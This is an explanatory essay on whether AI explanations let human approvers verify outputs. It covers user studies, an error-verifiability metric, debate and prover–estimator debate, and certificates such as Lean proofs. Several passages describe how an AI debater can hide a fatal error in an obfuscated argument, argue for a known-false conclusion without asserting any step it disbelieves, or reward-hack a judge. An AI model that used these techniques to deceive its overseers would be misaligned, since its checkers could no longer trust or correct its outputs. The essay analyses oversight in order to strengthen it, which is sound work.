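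Claims that a factor played no part in a model's output deserve the least trust. Barez and colleagues hold that a self-report alone cannot establish that a model has no hidden objective or deceptive reasoning, and the same caution applies to ordinary influences on its output. In Lindsey's experiment, the best models missed about four in five injected concepts, even though the prompt included a description of what to look for. If a model sincerely reports that it classified a patient by the cholesterol reading and that sex made no difference, the approver has a reason to look at the reading but almost no assurance that sex played no part.

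## Testing whether an explanation lets the approver check the output

Because sufficiency depends on the approver, a tester has to find out what approvers do with an explanation. The basic test is an experiment with four steps:

1. **Collect right and wrong outputs.** The tester must know which are which. The wrong ones should be errors that the AI system really made, because invented errors may be easier or harder to spot.
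2. **Have approvers judge outputs without the explanation.** They accept or reject each one with the time, tools and knowledge they would have at work.
3. **Have approvers judge outputs with the explanation.** These should be other approvers, or the same ones with different outputs, because somebody who has already judged an output may just repeat the verdict.
4. **Score right and wrong outputs separately.** The tester works out what share of the right outputs the approvers accepted and what share of the wrong ones they rejected, with and without the explanation.

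Approvers' scores with the explanation show whether they meet the required standard, such as 95% on both counts, and comparing them with the other scores shows whether the explanation helped.

The test needs many wrong outputs. An approver who catches 19 errors out of 20 scores 95%, but their true detection rate could easily be as low as 75%. Even if an approver catches every error, the tester needs 59 errors to be 95% confident that the true rate is above 95%. If one output in ten is wrong, finding 59 errors takes about 590 outputs. Researchers usually save effort by using a set with an unusually high share of errors. Approvers may be more alert in such a test than in a job where errors are rare, so the results could be too favourable.

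### Why plain accuracy misleads

As with the numbers near 8,633, an approver who accepts everything unread can have high accuracy, and may even score higher than one who checks. Suppose 900 of 1,000 outputs are right. An approver who accepts them all is 90% accurate but catches no errors. An approver who rejects 80 of the 100 wrong outputs, but also mistakenly rejects 120 of the right ones, is only 86% accurate.

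The approvers' accuracy is also a poor way to compare explanations. If an AI system is right more often than they are, anything that makes them agree with it more will raise their accuracy, even if they get no better at spotting its errors.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found a pattern like this among 240 people with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars. Each participant saw 16 listings and decided whether the asking price was reasonable or too high. An AI system gave advice that was right for 75% of the listings, according to three independent car experts. Half the participants also saw the system's written explanations.

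People with explanations followed correct advice 74.6% of the time, compared with 69.9% for people without them. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time, compared with 40.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their overall accuracy was about three percentage points higher, mainly because they agreed more with a system that was usually right. The study provides no evidence that the explanations helped them tell correct advice from wrong advice. Somebody who accepted all the advice would have scored 75%, and none of the four groups averaged more than 66.9%.

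### Error verifiability

Zhu and colleagues proposed their measure of error verifiability in April 2026. A rater, either a person or a language model, first judges the bare answer and then judges it with the explanation. (The two judgments may also come from different raters.) This sorts the answers into four cells:

| | Misjudged without the explanation | Judged correctly without the explanation |
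|---|---|---|
| **Answer is wrong** | A: the explanation needs to reveal the error | B: the rater should still reject the answer |
| **Answer is right** | C: the explanation needs to remove a mistaken doubt | D: the rater should still accept the answer |

In each cell, the tester finds the share of answers that the rater judges correctly with the explanation. The score is the average of the four shares:

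error verifiability = (A + B + C + D) / 4

A rater who accepts everything gets every answer in cells A and B wrong and every answer in C and D right. The score is (0 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5, the same as for tossing a coin. It stays at 0.5 whether the model is right 90% or 99% of the time.

A rater who ignores the explanation and repeats the first verdict also scores 0.5, even if 95% of the first verdicts were correct, because B and D are then 1 and A and C are 0. The score therefore measures what changes when the explanation is available, not how reliable the approvals are. To find out whether approvers meet a standard, a tester still needs the two separate shares from the four-step test.

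A score above 0.5 may also be partly due to raters judging the answer a second time, since they will correct some of their mistakes without help from the explanation. A tester could estimate this effect by having raters judge the answers twice without seeing an explanation and calculating the same score.

#### Students and AI raters

Zhu and colleagues tested 19 university students on 40 answers to competition-level maths problems, half of them wrong. Each student judged eight answers without the model's working and eight with it. They had up to four minutes for each and couldn't use a calculator or scratch paper. The students could already judge most answers correctly without the explanations, with an accuracy of 0.836. With the explanations, their accuracy was 0.809. The difference is about four judgments out of 152, which is too small to be good evidence that the explanations did harm,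 but there is no sign that they helped.

Three small commercial language models judged the same 40 answers. When they had to give a verdict immediately, their average accuracy rose from 0.550 without explanations to 0.848 with them. The study's design partly explains the size of this rise. The researchers had chosen half of the answers because AI raters misjudged them without an explanation, so accuracy without explanations was bound to be close to 0.5.

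When the AI raters could write out some reasoning first, they scored 0.850 on answers without explanations. Reading the explanation therefore helped them about as much as thinking about the problem. They scored 0.908 with both. An explanation may likewise help approvers more when they have no time to work through the problem than when they would do so anyway.

#### Better models, less detectable errors

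The researchers used only AI raters for their larger experiments. In one, they measured a small open model's answers to primary-school word problems at each stage of its training. The model was Tulu3.1-8B. Preference training, the third stage in the table, makes a model more likely to give the kind of reply that judges preferred when comparing two. Cell A contains the wrong answers that raters had accepted without seeing an explanation.

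| Stage | Model's accuracy | Error verifiability | Errors detected in cell A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training | 0.324 | 0.737 | 0.703 |
| Training on example answers | 0.659 | 0.854 | 0.717 |
| Preference training | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.602 |
| Final model | 0.882 | 0.839 | 0.656 |

Preference training made the model more accurate, but raters then detected fewer of the cell A errors. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training made all the explanations more fluent, including those for wrong answers, and so removed signs of a mistake. But on harder maths problems, the same stage of training raised the model's overall error verifiability from 0.755 to 0.779.

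The researchers also compared seven finished models. The more accurate ones tended to have lower scores, mostly because raters missed more of their errors. On the word problems, Llama3.1-8B was right 77.9% of the time and scored 0.804, while DeepSeek-V3 was right 95.9% of the time and scored 0.569. In cell A, raters detected 59.5% of Llama's errors but only 7.3% of DeepSeek's. But a model can be both accurate and verifiable. On the harder maths problems, Llama4-Maverick was right 90.3% of the time and had the highest score of the seven, 0.833.

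These comparisons don't establish that better models write more misleading explanations. A model that makes few errors probably makes them on difficult or ambiguous questions, where a rater would struggle regardless of the explanation. Sorting the answers by the rater's first verdict controls for this only roughly. A better experiment would pair the same wrong answers with explanations from different models. The figures for the most accurate models also depend on very few errors, since each test set had only 200 questions.

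The results are a good reason not to assume that explanations become easier to check as models improve. Rewriting the explanations in a clearer style didn't reliably raise the score either, but two methods that added outside information did.

The study's main limitation is its human part. Nineteen students can't represent approvers in general, and the AI raters are an imperfect substitute for human raters. In the settings the researchers went on to use, agreement between the AI raters' verdicts and the students' was about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A fluent but wrong explanation may deceive a language model and a person to different degrees. The study also covered only maths and multiple-choice questions, not code, medicine or law.

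### Experiments with people

Three other studies from 2026 tested larger numbers of people than Zhu and colleagues did, and each compared several kinds of supporting material.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people a table of facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about endangered animals. The system's own answers had all been correct, so the researchers had it write plausible false ones, which made up 30% of the entries on average. One group checked the entries against the full article, one saw the three passages most relevant to each entry, and one saw only an explanation by a language model.

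Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited school leavers because they wanted people who could follow an explanation but not solve the problem themselves. Each person judged eight AI answers, four of them wrong, to science and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. One of the five groups of 25 saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw either the model's full chain of thought, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer.

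In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people assess an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of which the system got wrong. Participants could use each verdict or decide that it needed more research. Everyone could open two source documents with a click. One group had no other explanation, one saw reasons for the verdict, and one saw reasons for the system's degree of certainty.

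A simple way to compare the groups is to subtract the share of wrong outputs each group accepted from the share of right outputs it accepted. This gap is 0 if acceptance has nothing to do with correctness, and 100 percentage points if approvers make no mistakes. An explanation that raises both shares equally leaves the gap unchanged, because it persuades approvers to accept more outputs without helping them tell right ones from wrong ones.

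| Study | Material shown with the output | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irons and colleagues | Full article | 91% | 26% | 65 |
| | Three passages | 84% | 19% | 65 |
| | Explanation | 98% | 59% | 39 |
| Palod and colleagues | Nothing | 60% | 54% | 6 |
| | Chain of thought | 75% | 54% | 21 |
| | Summary of it | 66% | 51% | 15 |
| | Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 16 |
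| | Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 |
| Mishra and colleagues | No explanation | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| | Explanation | 75% | 62% | 12 |
| Warren and colleagues | Documents only | 73% | 36% | 37 |
| | Documents and reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% | 37 |
| | Documents and reasons for the certainty | 71% | 32% | 39 |

The gaps are calculated from unrounded figures. The shares for Irons and colleagues are approximate because they are calculated from the published averages for accuracy and acceptance. Gaps can be compared only within a study, because the tasks differed in difficulty between studies. No group reached 95% on both right and wrong outputs.

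#### Passages and explanations

The study by Irons and colleagues shows that overall accuracy can hide large differences in how well people catch errors. The three groups' overall accuracy was 85.7%, 83.1% and 80.8%, and the differences weren't statistically significant. But people given passages caught roughly 81% of the errors, while people given explanations caught only about 41%. The explanation group's overall accuracy was still high because they accepted nearly all the right answers, which were the majority.

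People were also faster with the passages, taking 33 seconds per judgment versus 46 with the full article. They took just 25 seconds with explanations, but missed many more errors.

The harm was greatest for answers that summarised or combined several points, such as an article's main finding. For simple entries, such as where a study took place, the groups were about equally accurate. This comparison wasn't part of the main analysis, so it needs confirmation.

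#### False trust

Palod and colleagues measured "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. They conclude that only explanations giving arguments for and against an answer improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and that the other explanations were persuasive but not informative.

Their figures only partly support this. False trust was lowest (40.9%) when people saw arguments on both sides, but it was highest (47.3%) when they saw no explanation. The chain of thought also produced as large a gap between right and wrong answers as the two-sided arguments did, mainly by leading people to accept more right answers, while the two-sided arguments also led them to accept fewer wrong ones. An approver for whom a missed error would do serious harm has reason to prefer the two-sided arguments.

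These conclusions are tentative because the groups were small. If we treat the judgments as independent, a difference as large as the one between the gaps of 6 and 21 would arise by chance about one time in eight.

#### Agreement as a persuasive cue

Mishra and colleagues also tested the effect of showing people more of an AI system's workings. Some participants saw the overall advice along with two separate assessments, one based on a car's photographs and the other on its specifications. The researchers chose the listings so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed.

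Both assessments came from the same language model, so they could share the same mistakes, but participants treated agreement as confirmation. When the assessments agreed, showing them led participants to follow right advice more often (80.0%, up from 70.8%) but to override wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). When the assessments disagreed, showing them made almost no difference. An approver who sees two matching AI opinions should ask whether they are independent before counting the second as evidence.

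#### Confidence and helpfulness

Approvers' impressions of whether an explanation helped them are unreliable, although collecting them would take much less work than running these experiments. In the study by Irons and colleagues, average confidence was between 4.1 and 4.2 out of 5 in all three groups, although one group missed more than half of the errors. That group also had the most trust in the AI that had produced the answers.

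Palod and colleagues asked people whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. People said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments, which another model had written after the fact, but for only 56.5% of the chains of thought. When they found a chain of thought helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time but were right about it only 55.8% of the time, compared with 66.7% when they found it unhelpful.

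### Do explanations help only when they allow a check?

Fok and Weld argue that explanations rarely enable a person and an AI system to do better together than either would alone, because they rarely let the person verify the answer. Their reasoning is roughly that the person can improve on the system only by accepting its output when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. An account of how the system reached its answer helps them do this only if they can use it to work out whether the answer is right. Otherwise, it can only make them more or less willing to accept outputs in general.

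In the used-car study, explanations led people to agree with the system more often but did not make them better at detecting its errors. This fits well with Fok and Weld's argument, which Mishra and colleagues use to interpret the results, because the explanations described how the system had reached its advice but added no new evidence about the car.

The comparison of passages with explanations also fits the argument. Readers of the relevant passage can check whether the article supports the answer, which they can't do with only another model's explanation of what the article says. But the groups differed in other ways. Irons and colleagues had asked the model to justify each answer, so the explanations also included a recommended verdict, which the passages didn't. A fairer test of the argument would include a group with both the article and the explanation.

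The fact-checking study comes closer to this, because everyone had the documents. Explanations had no detectable effect on how often people relied on right or wrong verdicts. Perhaps a persuasive explanation has less influence on people who can easily check it, but the study can't establish that without a comparison group that lacked the documents. Explanations may also make people less likely to check the sources. Of the people given no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups given written explanations. This didn't measurably affect their decisions, but it could matter when an explanation misrepresents its sources.

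A wider review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), reports similar findings. In the studies it covers, people relied less on incorrect answers when the answers cited sources or contained noticeable inconsistencies, whereas explanations alone could increase reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make answers easier to check, while explanations may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. They also note that most studies record only whether people relied on an answer, not whether they tried to check it or succeeded.

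Students in the maths study could follow the working step by step, but they did just as well without it. So being able to check an explanation isn't enough for it to help. The explanation also has to make the answer easier to check, as the drawn path does in Fok and Weld's maze.

A stronger objection to the claim that explanations help *only* when they allow a check is that they can also give users a clue about whether to trust an answer. In Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, users learn to distrust answers that come with highlighted punctuation, although the highlights don't let them verify anything.

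Something similar may have happened with the chains of thought in the study by Palod and colleagues. By calculation from the published figures, about 56% of the chains that people found unhelpful came with wrong answers, compared with about 45% of those they found helpful. A muddled chain of thought was therefore weak evidence of an error, even for people who couldn't solve the problem. (Some of them may have spotted a specific mistake, which would count as a partial check.)

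Clues of this kind are less dependable than checks. They work only if explanations of wrong answers look worse than explanations of right ones, and the results on preference training suggest that developers may unintentionally remove this difference. If a model gives a factor pair for a prime number, multiplying the pair on a calculator will show the error, however well the model writes.

Fok and Weld's claim therefore seems too strong as a universal rule, but it is a good guide to which explanations to rely on. To test it properly, researchers would have to decide in advance which explanations allow a check. Otherwise they could count any explanation that helped as verifiable, which would make the claim true by definition. They would also have to keep everything except the explanation the same, which none of these experiments did. Claims that a number is composite would be convenient for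 such a test. One group of approvers would read "I tried small divisors" and another would see a pair of factors. Both groups would have the same numbers, the same calculator and the same one-minute limit.

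## Why a sincere and faithful explanation can still leave the output uncheckable

The approver may be unable to tell whether an output is right even when the model's explanation is sincere and describes the computation correctly and in full. The explanation may be too long to read, or rely on concepts the approver doesn't know. It may end in a trained judgement with no further reasons behind it, or contain a single mistake that nobody can find.

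### Too long, too technical, or without further reasons

Proving by division that a number is prime requires trying every prime up to the number's square root. For 8,933 that takes 24 divisions, but for a prime just above ten billion it takes 9,592. A model could do and truthfully report them all. Each line would be easy to check, but checking the whole list at five seconds a line would take more than 13 hours. Many tasks that people delegate to AI systems produce outputs like this. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of a long legal contract, in which every passage has to be right.

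A short explanation can be uncheckable because it uses concepts the approver doesn't know. To show that 8,633 is composite, a model could raise 2 to the power of 8,632, divide the result by 8,633 and report a remainder of 7,020. This is a proof because, by a theorem of Fermat's, the remainder would be 1 if 8,633 were prime. An approver who has never heard of the theorem can't see why the remainder shows that 8,633 is composite. The model could add a proof of the theorem, but that would make the explanation longer. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes the same trade-off for human experts, whose concepts let them argue much more compactly than they could to a layperson. It also says that experts often trust a concept because of long experience, not because they could derive it from simpler principles.

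Some explanations rest entirely on experience of past cases. Suppose a model trained on past scans classifies a lump as malignant, and its full and true explanation is that lumps that look like this have usually turned out to be malignant. The approver has no steps to follow. The model's track record may show that such judgements are right 95% of the time, but not whether this one is among the other 5%. Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge gained by step-by-step reasoning from knowledge gained by generalising from data, and methods that check an argument step by step can verify only the first kind.

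### One wrong step in a thousand

In the remaining case, the approver can follow every step but still can't judge the whole. Suppose a model's answer depends on each of 1,000 steps, and one is wrong. The approver can check one step a minute and has time to check 50. If they choose the steps at random, they have a 5% chance of finding the wrong one. To raise that to 95%, they would have to check 950 steps, which would take almost 16 hours.

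Finding no error in 50 steps is also very weak evidence that the whole argument is sound. If the approver initially thought the argument was equally likely to be sound or to contain a single wrong step, 50 successful checks should lower the probability of a wrong step only from 50% to about 49%.

Random checks work much better when there are many errors to find:

| Wrong steps among 1,000 | Chance that 50 random checks find at least one |
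|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 100 | more than 99% |

An approver can therefore rely on a sample of the steps if the answer would be wrong only when many steps were wrong. Chen and colleagues call such a computation robust. They argue that tasks based on human judgement should be robust anyway, since people make mistakes, and that asking several people and taking the majority answer can help make them robust. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) tested a method of this kind on artificial robust computations that consulted an outside source up to 67 million times, and their checker had to consult the source only about 76 times.

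If an answer depends on every reply from an outside source, such as a human expert, a checker has to check every reply, so no shortcut works for every computation. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) describes three assumptions that avoid this obstacle. The computation may be robust, the source may digitally sign its replies so that nobody has to ask again, or an honest opponent may help the checker by looking for errors.

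### How an author can believe every step

The model that wrote the 1,000 steps may be sincere. If it is 99.9% sure of each step, it will affirm any of them in a neutral session, so each one passes the test for sincerity. But if its confidence is accurate and its errors are independent, the chance that all 1,000 steps are right is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Philosophers call a similar case the preface paradox, in which an author stands by every statement in a book but admits in the preface that some of them must be wrong.

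The explanation is also faithful if the model took those steps, including the wrong one. But knowing that the explanation is sincere and faithful gives the approver no reason to check the wrong step before the others.

A model can even argue for a conclusion it knows to be false without asserting any step that it disbelieves. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe. Let F be the false conclusion, and choose some statement A that has a 50% chance of being true. Then argue for two claims:

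- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

If A is true, the second claim is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first claim is false, and the second counts as true in formal logic. So exactly one of the two is false, and the author doesn't know which. The author can split each claim again in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims. Only one is false, so each has a 99.9% chance of being true. The author is insincere about F, but a tester who asks about the claims one at a time won't discover this.

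### Checking claims by debate

An approver who can't find the error might get help from a second AI system. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method for this called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges between them. In one version, one debater supports its claim with several subclaims. The other debater picks the subclaim it disputes, and the first breaks that subclaim into smaller ones. They repeat this until the disputed point is small enough for the judge to check directly.

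*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming. One debater submits a large code change, and the other objects that a function returns a wrong value. The first traces the function step by step. The second disputes a step that calls a library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the company runs a different version of the library. The judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the code.

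Repeated splitting reduces how much the judge has to check. If each round halves the argument, ten rounds can narrow 1,000 steps to one. An opponent who knows where the error is can choose the half that contains it every time, so the judge only has to check the final step. Irving and colleagues proved that if the debaters had unlimited computing power and played perfectly, a judge capable only of quick checks could settle questions that would take an enormous computation to answer directly.

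Experiments on debate with real models have been moderately encouraging. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that a weak model judged answers better after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser, as long as the judge was above a certain level of capability. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that when a model solving maths problems was trained only to get high scores from a judge, its scores kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. Training by debate reduced this problem.

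### When neither debater can find the flaw

All of this depends on the opponent being able to find the error. An opponent who knows only that an error exists has to guess each time which half contains it. The chance of guessing right ten times in a row is about 1 in 1,000, so a single debate would be no better than checking one step at random.

Barnes and Christiano encountered this when they had people debate physics questions in front of judges who knew less physics. They changed the rules to stop debaters from being evasive or exploiting ambiguous words, but dishonest debaters could still often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. The researchers called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

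In the simplest illustration, an honest and a dishonest debater argue over whether RSA-2048 is prime. Its makers produced this 617-digit number by multiplying two primes, and it is extremely hard to factor. Both debaters know it is composite, because a quick test similar to Fermat's shows this. The dishonest debater nevertheless claims that it is prime. It picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X and none larger. It chooses X so that, as far as either debater can tell, the two claims are about equally likely to be true. At least one of them must be false, but the honest debater can't say which. If it could reliably tell, it could factor the number.

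A judge might be suspicious of this argument, since an honest debater can prove the opposite much more simply. Barnes and Christiano concede this but report that they could build less conspicuous examples for every physics question they studied. They did not systematically test whether other experts could find the errors.

The judge can't reject every long argument, because honest ones can look the same as dishonest ones. When the researchers partly wrote out two honest physics arguments, one had about 30 claims with less than half of it expanded. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single claim, which the researchers thought was probably too demanding. In both kinds of argument, nearly every claim the judge could check is true. One debater says an error is unlikely and the other says there is probably one somewhere, but neither can locate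 one. Failing to find an error is reassuring only if the judge has reason to think the searcher would have found one.

### Prover–estimator debate

One solution is to require the whole argument in writing, as *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) did in an earlier set of rules. For the code change, the first debater would have to document why every part of the code works. This gives up much of the saving that made debate attractive.

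In June 2025, the same three researchers proposed prover–estimator debate, which still splits up claims but no longer requires the opponent to find the error (summarised in Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025, *Prover-Estimator Debate*). One AI system, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each subclaim and doesn't have to work out which are true. The prover then chooses a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong, says whether the probability is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim in the next round. The prover gains points if the estimator's new probabilities show that the old one was wrong in that direction, and loses points otherwise. In the last round, a person's verdict replaces the estimator's probabilities.

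Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither system knows which. The estimator can rate each subclaim 90% likely to be true while maintaining that one must be false. Suppose the prover then bets that one of these ratings is too low, and the judge checks that subclaim. Nine times out of ten, the subclaim is true and the prover gains 0.1 points. One time in ten, it is false and the prover loses 0.9. The prover gains nothing on average, so it no longer benefits from hiding an error where nobody can find it.

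#### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem published in 2025 relied on a faulty definition of stability, one of its main assumptions. The corrected version, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in July 2026, gives two guarantees:

- **A truthful prover does well.** If it can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable, its average score is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does. Here d is the number of levels in the argument, and ρ (rho) measures how sensitive each claim is to errors in its subclaims.
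- **An untruthful prover does worse.** For any prover, there is an estimator, with not too much more computing power, that limits the prover's average score to its share of correct answers times 1/ρ^(d+1), plus a small margin.

With ρ = 2 and three levels, a prover that is always right scores at least 0.0625. One that is right 80% of the time can be limited to a score of 0.05 plus the margin. Training a prover to maximise its score therefore encourages correct answers.

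An argument is stable if small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. If two-thirds of them did, ρ is 4. But if a claim needs all ten of its subclaims, ten doubts of 1% can add up to 10%, so ρ is 10. For an argument of 1,000 steps, with three levels of claims that each need all ten of their subclaims, the guaranteed score falls to 1/10,000. Training would then need around 1,000 debates to produce a useful signal, so the method saves little or nothing over checking every step.

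Stability matters only for the first guarantee. The estimator can defeat a prover's correct but unstable argument just as it would defeat a false one. This was Barnes's main objection in the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. She praised the mathematics but wrote that the method doesn't solve the examples in her original account, because the hard part was always telling good long arguments from bad ones, and it is easy to reject both. Brown-Cohen and Irving agree that it is unknown whether most questions have stable arguments. They suggest looking for independent pieces of evidence, which works for many scientific questions but hardly works for a proof in which every step is necessary.

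The other assumptions are also demanding. The prover and the estimator must have similar knowledge, and Irving accepts that the guarantee fails if the prover is a much stronger model. The person who judges the last round must be right, since a consistent human bias could reward a false answer. The estimator needs far more computing power as the number of subclaims per round grows. In the theorem, one factor in the computing power required rises from 64 for two subclaims to about a billion for ten. The proof uses the correct answers to construct the estimator, so it shows that a good estimator exists but not that training will find it.

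The only published attempt to train such a prover-estimator pair end to end failed. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, used small open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to answer questions about long texts. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, the prover hardly changed its behaviour, and its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives the rules create and what the models can learn through training. Models this small may also have been too weak for the task. Because training failed, the experiment could not test obfuscated arguments.

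Even if training succeeded, the guarantee would be only that the model answers most questions correctly, so any single debate could still reach a wrong answer. An approver judging one output would have better reason to trust the model, but might be no more able to check that output.

### Does a complete account contain what the approver needs?

A complete and faithful account may still lack something the approver needs, because it covers only what the model used to produce the output. Fermat's test shows that 8,633 is composite without finding a factor, so a complete account of the test doesn't include 89 × 97. If a model bases a diagnosis on a blood sample labeled with the wrong patient's name, a complete account will include the reading and its effect on the diagnosis, but not the fact that the sample came from somebody else.

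In other cases, the approver could work out the information from the account, but that is too weak a standard for saying the account contains it. By that standard, the number 8,633 already contains its factors, and nobody needs an explanation. The 1,000 steps also contain the error, but an approver with 50 minutes will probably miss it. In the maths experiment described earlier, students judged a model's answers no better when they could read its full working.

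The objection holds for an approver with unlimited time and knowledge, as long as the output's correctness follows from the account. That person could read all 9,592 divisions, learn Fermat's theorem and check every step of a long argument. Real approvers need someone to do part of this work for them.

A small addition to an explanation can greatly reduce the work of checking. Suppose a model divides 8,633 by one prime after another and lists all 24 divisions, the last of which gives 89 × 97. An approver who has one minute, starts at the top and takes five seconds a line will see only 12 failed divisions. If the model adds "only the last line matters", the approver can finish in a few seconds. The added sentence contains no new information about the computation, but it makes the explanation sufficient for checking.

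## Getting an explanation that the approver can check

If the model's own explanation isn't enough for an approver to check an output, the approver can ask for something else to check it with. The table lists four options, starting with the one that requires the least trust.

| What the approver gets | What the approver still has to trust |
|---|---|
| A certificate, such as a factor pair or a computer-checked proof | The program that checks it, if there is one |
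| Source passages, or links from each claim to the data behind it | The sources, and the choice of what to show |
| An explanation with outside information added, such as the results of a fact-check | Whoever supplied the information |
| An explanation from a model trained to be easy to check | That the training worked for outputs like this one |

### Certificates

A factor pair proves that a number is composite, and the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt showed in 1975 that primes have a different kind of certificate. To certify that 8,933 is prime, a model can supply the number 2 and the factorisation 8,932 = 2 × 2 × 7 × 11 × 29. The approver raises 2 to the power of 8,932, divides the result by 8,933 and gets a remainder of 1. They then repeat the calculation with the exponents 8,932/2, 8,932/7, 8,932/11 and 8,932/29, which gives remainders of 8,932, 3,868, 8,798 and 4,653. Because the first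 remainder is 1 and none of the others is, 8,933 is prime by a standard theorem.

Few people could do this on a pocket calculator, but a short program does it instantly. The approver then has to trust the program and the theorem instead of the model.

Proof assistants extend this idea to almost any mathematical claim. In Lean, which many mathematicians use, an author writes a statement and its proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks every step against fixed rules. If the kernel accepts the proof, the statement follows from Lean's axioms and the definitions the author used. An author could cheat by adding an axiom, but Lean can list the axioms a proof relies on, so an approver can look for unfamiliar ones. The approver doesn't need to know how the model found the proof or whether it believes the result.

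#### Proving the wrong statement

Lean's kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement matches what the approver had in mind. Suppose an approver wants proof that a payment program never lets an account go below zero. The model represents balances as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) and proves that the balance after any withdrawal is at least zero. Lean accepts the proof, but the same claim could be proved for any withdrawal rule, because Lean's natural numbers include no negative values and it evaluates 3 − 5 as 0. The real program might still take an account from 3 to −2.

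Assumptions can cause the same trouble. The statement "every prime between 8,630 and 8,640 is even" is provably true but uninformative, because there are no primes in that range. A long theorem can contain an unnoticed assumption that nothing satisfies, and then its proof is just as uninformative.

Certificates can therefore fail in two ways. If a proof contains a bad step, the kernel rejects it, though the claim may still be true, just as a number may be composite even if the factors offered for it are wrong. If the proof is valid but the statement is wrong, the kernel accepts it, and the approver has to catch the error by reading the statement and its definitions or by testing the statement on a case they understand. For example, they could ask for a proof that the program refuses to pay out 5 from an account that holds 3. Checking the statement is usually much less work than reading the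 proof, but a statement in research mathematics may depend on many layers of definitions.

#### 722 manuscripts, some with certificates

In October 2026, OpenAI published a collection of mathematical results by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that many of the proofs come with Lean versions and that the company will add more as it obtains them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the 722 manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems.

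If one of these results has a Lean proof, a mathematician who wants to rely on it can run the kernel and concentrate on whether the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript. If it doesn't, they have to check every step of the argument. This can take experts months or years for a major result, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* points out. OpenAI warns that some of the results without Lean proofs could contain issues. It plans to publish corrections as new versions and keep the old ones public.

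A certificate also removes a worry about how results were selected. International Business Times reports that OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough. Selecting for significance could favour errors, because a flawed proof can reach any conclusion, however spectacular. Readers of an uncertified proof therefore have reason to ask how many attempts OpenAI discarded and why, but a valid Lean proof of the right statement is equally good whether it came from one attempt or 4,000.

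The release includes abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 of the 372 families. For the rest, outsiders have little basis for judging whether the model reached its result the way the manuscript suggests. They can still accept a certified theorem without knowing how the model found it.

The main drawback of certificates is the work of producing them, and OpenAI had not finished that work when it published the manuscripts. A formal proof also doesn't establish that a theorem is new or interesting, or that the manuscript credits earlier work properly. Many outputs that people have to approve, such as the choice between the two nurses, can't have a certificate.

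### Evidence the approver can inspect

Where there is no certificate, approvers may still be able to look at the evidence. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who saw the relevant passages of an article caught about twice as many errors as people who saw a model's explanation. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, developed a similar approach for claims that come from a calculation rather than a text.

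In one example, a product manager asks a chatbot where an online shop is losing its mobile customers. The chatbot replies that in South Africa, 31.3% of users leave between putting something in the cart and starting to check out. The reply doesn't make clear whether this is 31.3% of all South African mobile visitors or of those who put something in the cart. Today's chatbots usually offer the program code behind such an answer, but this manager can't read code.

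With the new technique, the manager moves the cursor over "31.3%" and a panel shows the steps of the calculation. The system selected mobile sessions from South Africa and found that 67.3% of them reached the cart and 36% reached the checkout. The 31.3% is the difference between the two, so it is a share of all the visitors. About 47% of those who reached the cart left before the checkout, so a manager who took 31.3% to be that figure would have badly underestimated the problem.

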